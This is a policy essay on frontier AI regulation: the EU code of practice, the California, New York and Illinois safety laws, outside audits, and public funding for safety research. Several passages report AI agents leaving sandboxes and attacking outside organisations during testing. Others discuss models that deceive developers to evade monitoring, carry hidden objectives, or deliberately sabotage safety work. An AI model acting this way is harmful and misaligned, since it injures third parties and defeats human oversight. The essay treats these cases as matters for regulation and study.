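Independent experts drafted the EU's code, and Meta's refusal to sign it suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. Still, much of the content was familiar to the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the third draft with measures that leading developers had already adopted voluntarily. A code like this helps mostly by getting careless companies to adopt practices that careful ones already follow, and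 by making those practices harder to abandon.

The companies' influence continues after the drafting. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office has to judge compliance partly by criteria that the developers define themselves. Developers choose what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. That would help officials compare companies, but if every developer chose a lax limit, none would stand out. The Commission would eventually have to say that some limits are too lax, as it has begun to do with marginal-risk clauses.

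### Keeping the text current

If time horizons double every four months, they grew 16-fold in the 16 months after the Commission published the code in July 2025. A document that named particular benchmarks then would already be out of date.

One remedy is scheduled revision. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and normally update the report on their most capable models every six months. The Act also directs the AI Office to encourage revision of the code itself. At the same growth rate, though, horizons still grow 2.8-fold between six-monthly reports and eightfold between annual reassessments. The code therefore also requires an earlier update if a serious incident or new ability undermines the original reasoning.

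The other remedy is outcome-based wording, which states the result a company must achieve and lets it choose the means. "State of the art" will mean something different in 2028 without anyone amending the code, and a developer that finds a better safeguard can use it. But a company can't be sure in advance that it has complied, and officials may have to argue each case. The code is more exact about security, which is easier to specify. For example, encryption during transport and storage should have at least 256-bit security.

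### Paper compliance

A company can produce every document and still run unsafe tests. In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI responsibly. During tests in 2026, its Claude models attacked three outside organisations. An auditor's check of how a company manages its work doesn't guarantee that its models will stay in their sandboxes. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both signed the EU's code, which lists sandboxes among its security measures.

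Several features of the code make it harder to comply only on paper. The AI Office can ask for more random samples of a model's behaviour, so a developer can't show only the flattering ones. Outside evaluators can report their own findings. The code presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly only if the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns that part of the code into a detailed checklist. This should help companies that mean well, though a checklist is also easy to satisfy on paper.

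These features work only if someone checks. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, and they are right to prioritise this. The Commission already has the power to run its own evaluations, and repeating a few of the tests that companies say their models passed, without warning, would reveal more than another round of questionnaires.

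## Disclosure duties, incident reporting and outside audits

A government that can't repeat a company's safety tests can still make the company publish its safety plans, report serious incidents and allow outside audits. None of these duties requires the company to get official permission or delay a release. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring published plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires outside audits.

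### What California makes developers disclose

Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, those above both its compute and revenue thresholds. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, according to the law's text on AGORA. The subjects include how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year.

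The framework only has to address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people falls outside the definition, however much harm it does in total.

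A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are probably the most valuable disclosure in the law, since companies use their strongest models for months before releasing them, but the public never sees the summaries.

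SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can make the change before explaining it. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise them for breaking their own frameworks.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of the total. The Attorney General could allege several violations at once, and a company caught lying about safety might lose customers, but the fine itself is unlikely to worry a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

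### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell officials what a published report leaves out. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

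Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but not any report that accuses them personally. In court, the employee only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

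This protection is strong but covers only a small group. An engineer with no safety duties who discovers a hidden test result must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people an employee may tell doesn't include journalists or foreign parliaments, so an employee who wanted to testify to Byrne's committee would need some other protection.

### How New York and Illinois differ

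New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. The department's experience supervising banks and insurers is useful, but its examiners will have to learn about AI.

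| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
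| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Sources disagree about two of these entries. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California, and other law firms agree. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says most duties, including incident reporting, start in 2028. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft says incident reporting starts in 2027.

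### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 colleagues, is more a guide to carrying out SB 53 than a scorecard. It explains the law as a response to the evidence dilemma: the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it. According to the report, previously hypothetical risks were documented in the law's first year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases.

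They call the law a critical first step and name three things California still has to do:

- build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies
- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research

Officials also have to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to look at first.

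Several contributors have an interest in the outcome. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group that proposed the "trust but verify" approach, has joined Anthropic. A reader might therefore discount their praise for the approach a little, but their list of gaps is more convincing because they had more reason to understate them.

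California's incident reporting started slowly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted early on that the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system and was taking reports through contact details on its website. The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, but doesn't define "discover". The office must produce anonymised summaries of incidents from 1 January 2027, and until the first one is out, outsiders can't tell how well the system works.

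### What a deadline would have changed for Australia

Australia received late notice of the incident involving its Medicare portal. A legal deadline seems the obvious remedy, but California already had one. Under SB 53, a developer must report an event only if it is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
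- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Unauthorised access to a health insurance portal isn't reportable under California's law unless someone is hurt or the model also deceives its developer. Reportable incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services. State officials may pass reports to the federal government, the legislature, the governor and state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. Australia's own data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the breach.

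A shorter deadline would have helped only if Australia also had a law that covered break-ins without injuries and required the developer to warn the victim. Under such a law, if a developer discovered a break-in on 1 June, the victim would know by 4 June with a 72-hour limit and by 16 June with a 15-day limit. Those 12 days could matter a great deal to a health insurer that needs to close the weak point and find out whose records the agents saw.

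A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help if the developer doesn't notice the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report. If that finding counts as the discovery of a reportable incident, the reporting period would have started four days after the public disclosure, with a 72-hour limit expiring on 23 July and California's on 4 August.

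This is why OpenAI's own proposal is a good one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Illinois addresses part of the problem by starting its 72-hour reporting period when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). A company therefore can't wait until it finishes investigating to count the incident as discovered.

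Very short deadlines produce thin reports, because a company may know little after three days. California lets developers amend their reports later. The EU's code of practice varies the deadline by type of incident, allowing two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both are sensible ways to get an early warning while accepting that the first report may be incomplete.

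### The federal early-warning protocol

The Super Intelligence Force seeks reports on a wider range of events than California does, and the events need not injure anyone. According to the White House account that NDTV carried, it will develop ways for companies to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.)

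Nobody has decided whether reporting will be mandatory. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, said in October that the Force was considering a requirement. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. The Force can't create a legal duty itself, so a general requirement would probably need an act of Congress.

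Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and also to have candid conversations with the companies. These aims conflict because a company will be less candid with an official who might prosecute it, and the Force is also setting up a committee to coordinate law enforcement. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A similar system for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for the damage they cause and for anything they hide.

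California could make a voluntary federal protocol enforceable. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal version is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal version would then break California law if it failed to comply. Companies would have to file only one report, and the Force would gain a legal sanction it can't create on its own.

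### Three kinds of outside audit

From January 2028, every large frontier developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance each year. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the audit report, and the public gets a redacted summary. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of a broader shift away from relying on what developers say about themselves.

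California has so far worked on building a supply of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

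The idea behind SB 813 resembles one in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would choose among the licensed regulators. Hadfield was also one of four outside experts who advised on a report that California published in November 2026, which recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators agree, developers will have to hire the kind of auditors that the two laws provide for.

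The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had signed it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. A company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee receives the findings and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

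| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to hire an auditor | Yes, from 2028 | None reported | Voluntary promise |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the safety framework | Safety and risk (SB 813), compliance with state law (AB 1405) | Controls, monitoring and detection |
| Access | Set out in the law | No terms reported | No terms reported |
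| Independence | No financial interest in the developer | State standards for registered auditors | "Independent", with no reported definition |
| Payment | Developer hires the auditor | No rule reported | Company hires the auditor |
| Who sees the findings | State officials, with a redacted summary for the public | No rule reported | Board committee |
| Auditor's liability for a bad audit | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | None in the accord |

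A signatory could ignore the accord without breaking any law. Falsely telling customers that it had passed an audit would be riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers.

### Can outsiders trust a disclosure or an audit?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both are right, since a published promise at least gives a whistleblower or prosecutor something to compare with the company's conduct, but someone still has to make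 the comparison. Illinois is the only one of the three states that has arranged for regular comparisons.

An audit is useful only if the auditor can choose what to look at. Suppose a developer made 400 decisions under its framework in a year and broke its own rules in eight of them. If an auditor examines a random share *s* of the decisions and there are *k* violations, then:

chance of finding at least one violation ≈ 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

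An auditor who reads 50 of the files at random, or 12.5%, has about a 66% chance of finding a violation, and one who reads 150 has about a 98% chance. If the company picks the files, either chance could be zero. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access among the subjects that the Illinois law regulates, and the state should make sure that access includes random samples.

TechNet, an industry group, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. That reply addresses who could do the audits, but not what they should measure. In a compliance audit, the standard is the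 company's own framework, so an auditor can check whether a promised test took place without deciding whether the test was good enough. As a result, a company with a weak framework can pass easily.

Payment is a more serious problem, because an auditor who annoys a client may lose the contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants cut their emissions.

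Governments could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would randomly assign an auditor from a registry like California's, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. A second team can repeat a hacking test fairly easily, but it can't determine by measurement whether a company's safeguards were adequate. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, random assignment might also give a company a weak one. These problems are good reasons to start with repeatable tests, but they don't justify letting developers choose their own auditors.

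Making auditors liable for careless work would give them another reason to be honest. But if an auditor could owe damages for an AI catastrophe, small specialist firms might leave the market, and the large firms that stayed would probably fill their reports with disclaimers. Removing careless auditors from the registry would be a milder penalty and much easier to apply.

### Secrets and conflicting state rules

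Detailed reports could help attackers by describing a weakness before anyone has fixed it. SB 53 therefore lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law. These protections are necessary, but they let a company hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. As with METR's redacted study at Anthropic, readers have to trust the people who saw the full version. A state official or auditor with the right to read the redacted passages could tell readers whether the redactions were justified.

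Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an emerging patchwork. But the differences are still small for frontier developers. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance except for the Illinois audits. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual 15-day limit, and no state's law forbids what another requires. Illinois legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so most frontier developers will probably follow the strictest rules everywhere.

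The complaint will become more serious if the laws diverge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's November recommendations would have the state write its own safety standards. A developer might then need different tests for different states, and its safety staff would spend time reformatting results instead of working on the model. States could avoid much of this without waiting for Congress by accepting each other's audits and using a single form for incident reports.

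## Public money for safety research and government expertise

Anyone who checks a developer's work, such as an auditor or a licensing official, needs existing tests and enough knowledge to understand the results. Governments pay for both because companies have too little reason to fund all the useful safety research, and officials without their own expertise have to take the companies' word for what their models can do.

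### The economic case

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and the provider can't easily exclude anyone. Paul Samuelson set out the theory in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Published safety research fits this definition well, because once a team describes a better way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it for free.

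Suppose such a method costs £10 million to develop and is worth £4 million to each of five developers and £30 million to the public. The total benefit is £50 million, but no developer will pay £10 million for something worth £4 million to it. If the five split the cost, each would gain £2 million, but each would gain more by letting the other four pay.

The shortfall can be large even when companies do some of the research. Assume that spending *x* produces a total benefit of *B*√*x*, so each extra pound adds less than the one before, and that one company receives a share *s* of the benefit. If nobody else pays, it stops when an extra pound brings back only a pound:

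*sB*/(2√*x*) = 1, so *x* = (*sB*/2)²

If the benefit of safety research grows with the square root of spending, a company that receives a tenth of the benefit spends a hundredth of the amount that would be best for society. The square root is an assumption, and the gap could be smaller, but a company that receives only part of the benefit always spends too little.

Some safety work isn't a public good. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, and a fix for a bug in one company's training code helps nobody else. Public money does more good when it funds general methods and shared tools, such as Inspect, AISI's free software for running AI evaluations, which DSIT (2026) calls an international reference point. Even OpenAI partly accepts this argument. When it joined a British grant programme, its research vice president, Mia Glaese, said no single organisation would solve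 the hardest problems in isolation, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The same problem exists between countries. If Britain pays for a better test, Canada can use it for free, so each government has some reason to wait for another to pay.

### The case against

AI companies have the best models and many of the people who understand them. An outside researcher can study an open-weight model in detail, but can usually use a closed one only through the same interface as a customer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, shows how much access matters. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

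Public money can also push up salaries without producing much more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a large part of US government research spending went to higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their numbers can't grow quickly. If a grant recipient hires someone away from Anthropic's safety team, the same research may be done at a higher price.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly because goals are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a funder may pay for higher safety scores that a bigger model would have achieved anyway.

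Safety research can be hard to separate from capabilities research, even within one project. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have a British grant to make the results of AI training more predictable, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, and a developer could adopt that change without using the research to make models safer.

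These are good reasons to choose projects carefully, but not to leave the work to the companies, which have an even stronger incentive to pick safety research that improves their products. A public funder can ask whether a project would make a model safer at the same level of capability and look for researchers outside the small group that developers already employ.

### What governments buy

Public money in this area pays for four different things, and headline figures for "AI safety" often combine them. The amounts below cover different periods, so adding them together would not give an annual total.

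| Purchase | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | £66 million a year for AISI, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year for the federal AI centre |
| Research grants | £27 million for alignment, partly from companies and charities, and £5 million for AI security | $20 million programme on safe learning systems, launched in 2023 and partly funded by philanthropy |
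| Computing power | Up to £250 million for researchers' cloud capacity | National Science Foundation centre to widen access |
| Defensive technology | £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber programmes | Part of $20 million for two centres, one of them on cyberattacks against infrastructure |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to its *About* page. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a settlement of £240 million for AISI in June 2025, which must cover several years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million but gives no period for it. If it covers the same years as the £240 million, it would raise AISI's budget by half, to about £99 million a year.

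The US centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A November Associated Press story, carried by WSOC-TV, put this at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. One-ninth would be closer, since AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The Associated Press story also gave CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

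A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would double the centre's budget to $20 million, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. He proposed the larger sum in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it. Members of both parties apparently agree that the centre is too small, which makes three years of flat funding harder to defend.

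Canada's institute started in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers and policy specialists, because the office also enforces the AI Act. It has contracted out some technical work on risks such as cyber offence and loss of control, through a tender of about €9 million. Contractors are quicker to find than permanent staff, but they take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

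AISI has priority access to a British public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole programme, which serves many kinds of research, so it is a poor guide to AISI's share. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, lists the £250 million for cloud capacity. In the United States, the new centre will help the National Science Foundation give researchers more computing power and other resources, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). Such access helps with the public-good problem only if some of it goes to safety, since university teams can use the same processors to make models more capable.

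Spending on defensive technology can be useful even if nobody learns how to align a model. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two British pilots have already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The government also promises to support AI verification, meaning ways to check claims about how a developer built and tested a system. In the US, Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights* describes two centres run by the nonprofit MITRE, one of which focuses on manufacturing.

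*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry group techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in October's British Budget. AISI gets £120 million of that (29%), and the rest goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. This balance is reasonable for a country that can't control what foreign developers release, but it means most of the "AI security" money won't help ministers learn anything about the next model.

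### How small are these sums?

Frontier developers spend vastly more. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* put OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month in March 2026 and its projected loss for the year at $14 billion. If revenue had stayed at that level all year:

- spending = 12 × $2 billion + $14 billion = $38 billion a year, or about $4.3 million an hour
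- AISI's annual budget: $88 million ÷ $4.3 million ≈ 20 hours of OpenAI's spending
- the US centre's annual budget: $10 million ÷ $4.3 million ≈ 2.3 hours

This is a rough estimate from press figures, and the comparison isn't fair because most of OpenAI's money goes on training and running models, which a testing institute doesn't have to do. It would be better to compare AISI's budget with the developers' own safety budgets, but developers don't publish those in a comparable form. If OpenAI spent 1% of that total on safety, that would be $380 million, more than four times AISI's budget.

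Another million pounds would probably be useful for testing. Two models solved AISI's hardest cyber test the first time AISI used it, so there was enough work for a second team to build the next one.

### One grant programme from call to result

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened applications for the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million in funding available. The official call, *The Alignment Project*, set two main research questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

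The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* listed a deadline of 10 September, with first decisions a week later. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If staff kept to that timetable, they reviewed about 114 a day, which is fast for research proposals.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two rounds of selection. Staff first assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. That is about 7.5% of all applicants but 59% of the shortlist, so most rejections came in the quick first round.

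AISI announced the winners in February 2026, 205 days after the call opened. By then, the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. AISI singled out three projects, including the Stanford work on training. Another is from LawZero, a nonprofit building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. In the third, economists at Yale and MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a deployed system should remember or forget. Funding economists and physicists was sensible because it brings more people into alignment research instead of competing for those already in it.

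The programme has conflicts of interest, though. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, sits on the project's advisory board. Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, is also an adviser, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or 21% of the fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders. AISI didn't say in its announcement whether the advisory board helped choose projects or whether Bengio stood aside when LawZero's was considered. The process may well have been proper, and excluding everyone with ties to alignment research would leave few reviewers. Publishing who stood aside from which decision would take AISI almost no effort.

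The project's website describes the grants but no findings, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't said whether the government has used any of the work. Ten months is a short time for research. Under the earlier £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, AISI required regular meetings and progress reports against agreed measures. If AISI published summaries of reports like these, the public could see what it is getting for its money.

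The next round has also been delayed. In February, the government promised to open it in the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling applicants it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't keep a research team together through such a gap without knowing whether there will be another funding call.

Funders can judge research more easily when they can measure its results, as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did with its AI Cyber Challenge. The contest, launched in 2023, asked teams to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Alignment funders could similarly plant hidden goals in models,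 as the Anthropic researchers did, and pay the teams that find them. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, so winning wouldn't prove that a method works on real models, but failing would be evidence that it doesn't.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

The OpenAI safety job that IBTimes UK describes pays $295,000 to $445,000 a year. AISI's 2025 adverts offered technical staff up to about £145,000, or roughly $193,000, including a large allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. US law caps most federal salaries at just under $200,000. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

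Britain could match the companies' salaries. Paying 100 specialists $370,000 each, the midpoint of OpenAI's range, would cost $37 million, or 42% of AISI's annual budget. The US centre's whole budget would pay for 27 such people. These calculations exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company.

AISI instead offers early access to frontier models, plenty of computing power and direct contact with ministers. This works for some people. The New York Times report describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who went to Harvard and chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco. He leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. But people in their twenties are usually easier to recruit with a mission than people with children and a London mortgage.

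Keeping senior staff is difficult too. In June 2026, Adam Beaumont was AISI's interim director and Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist. In September, Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, Irving had left his post, and de Zoete and Burnikell were writing to the Prime Minister as directors. That is a lot of change in half a year for an institute whose value depends on what its staff know, although some of these moves are promotions and a young organisation can benefit from new leaders.

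Kratsios's solution is the "tour of duty", in which a specialist works for the government for a year or two. DSIT runs an Expert Exchange Programme that brings in outsiders, and has set up a team to recruit leading AI specialists. Short stays bring in recent knowledge of how the companies work, which goes out of date quickly. They also mean that an official who tests a company's models may soon be asking that company for a job.

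Existing rules deal with part of this. US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, so a former developer with shares in the company usually has to sell them or stay away from its models. Shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. Senior British civil servants need approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave. Banning former company staff altogether would be a mistake, since Leung came from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and AISI would have been much weaker without them. A narrower rule would do less damage. It would bar staff from testing a former employer's models for their first year and require the institute to publish a list of who has stood aside from what.

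The institutions can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, twice the £100 million the Treasury is providing. The credits cost the companies much less than their list price, and they could be very useful to the scientists. But a lab that builds its work around two companies' models will be in an awkward position when another part of the government wants to restrict those models.

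### If AI does much of the research

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. If AI agents can also do a good part of safety research, a public grant budget that mostly pays for researchers' time may be poorly allocated.

Take an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 and assume that 70% of it pays for coding and running experiments and 30% for choosing questions and checking answers. If agents cut the cost of the first part by 90%, the project costs:

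£450,000 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = £166,500

The same fund could then support 2.7 times as many projects. But choosing and checking would take up 81% of the cost, and the fund would need 2.7 times as many people able to do this work, so the shortage of experienced researchers would get worse.

METR's failure to get useful evaluation designs out of models suggests that judgement is still the harder part to automate. Safety research has the added problem that a secretly misaligned model could do the work badly on purpose. Funders who want to use agents should therefore pay first for ways to check them, such as giving them problems whose answers the funder already knows.

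Automation would also strengthen the companies' advantage, since they get to use their strongest models first. A government could bargain for research access to those models as well as testing access, so that university teams could use them for alignment research before release. It could also make grants more flexible by combining a smaller core grant with a reserve for computing or model credits. A team that has to name its staff and methods two years in advance can't easily change course when a better model comes out in month three. AISI already offers grant holders computing credits, so it wouldn't need a new kind of grant.

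## What a country can do about models built abroad

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China. A British licensing law could formally apply to them, but British officials can't enter their offices or shut down their servers in those countries. Sarah Edwards, the MP chairing a Business and Trade Committee hearing on AI and the workforce, said that the two countries were probably the dominant players and that Britain lacked the same scale of resources. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet, which could move the work abroad.

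A parliament can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world, but enforcing it abroad is much harder. A regulator generally needs another government's consent to act on that government's territory, and American courts generally won't collect a foreign government's fines. In practice, a country's power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer has or wants in that country, such as customers, staff or data centres.

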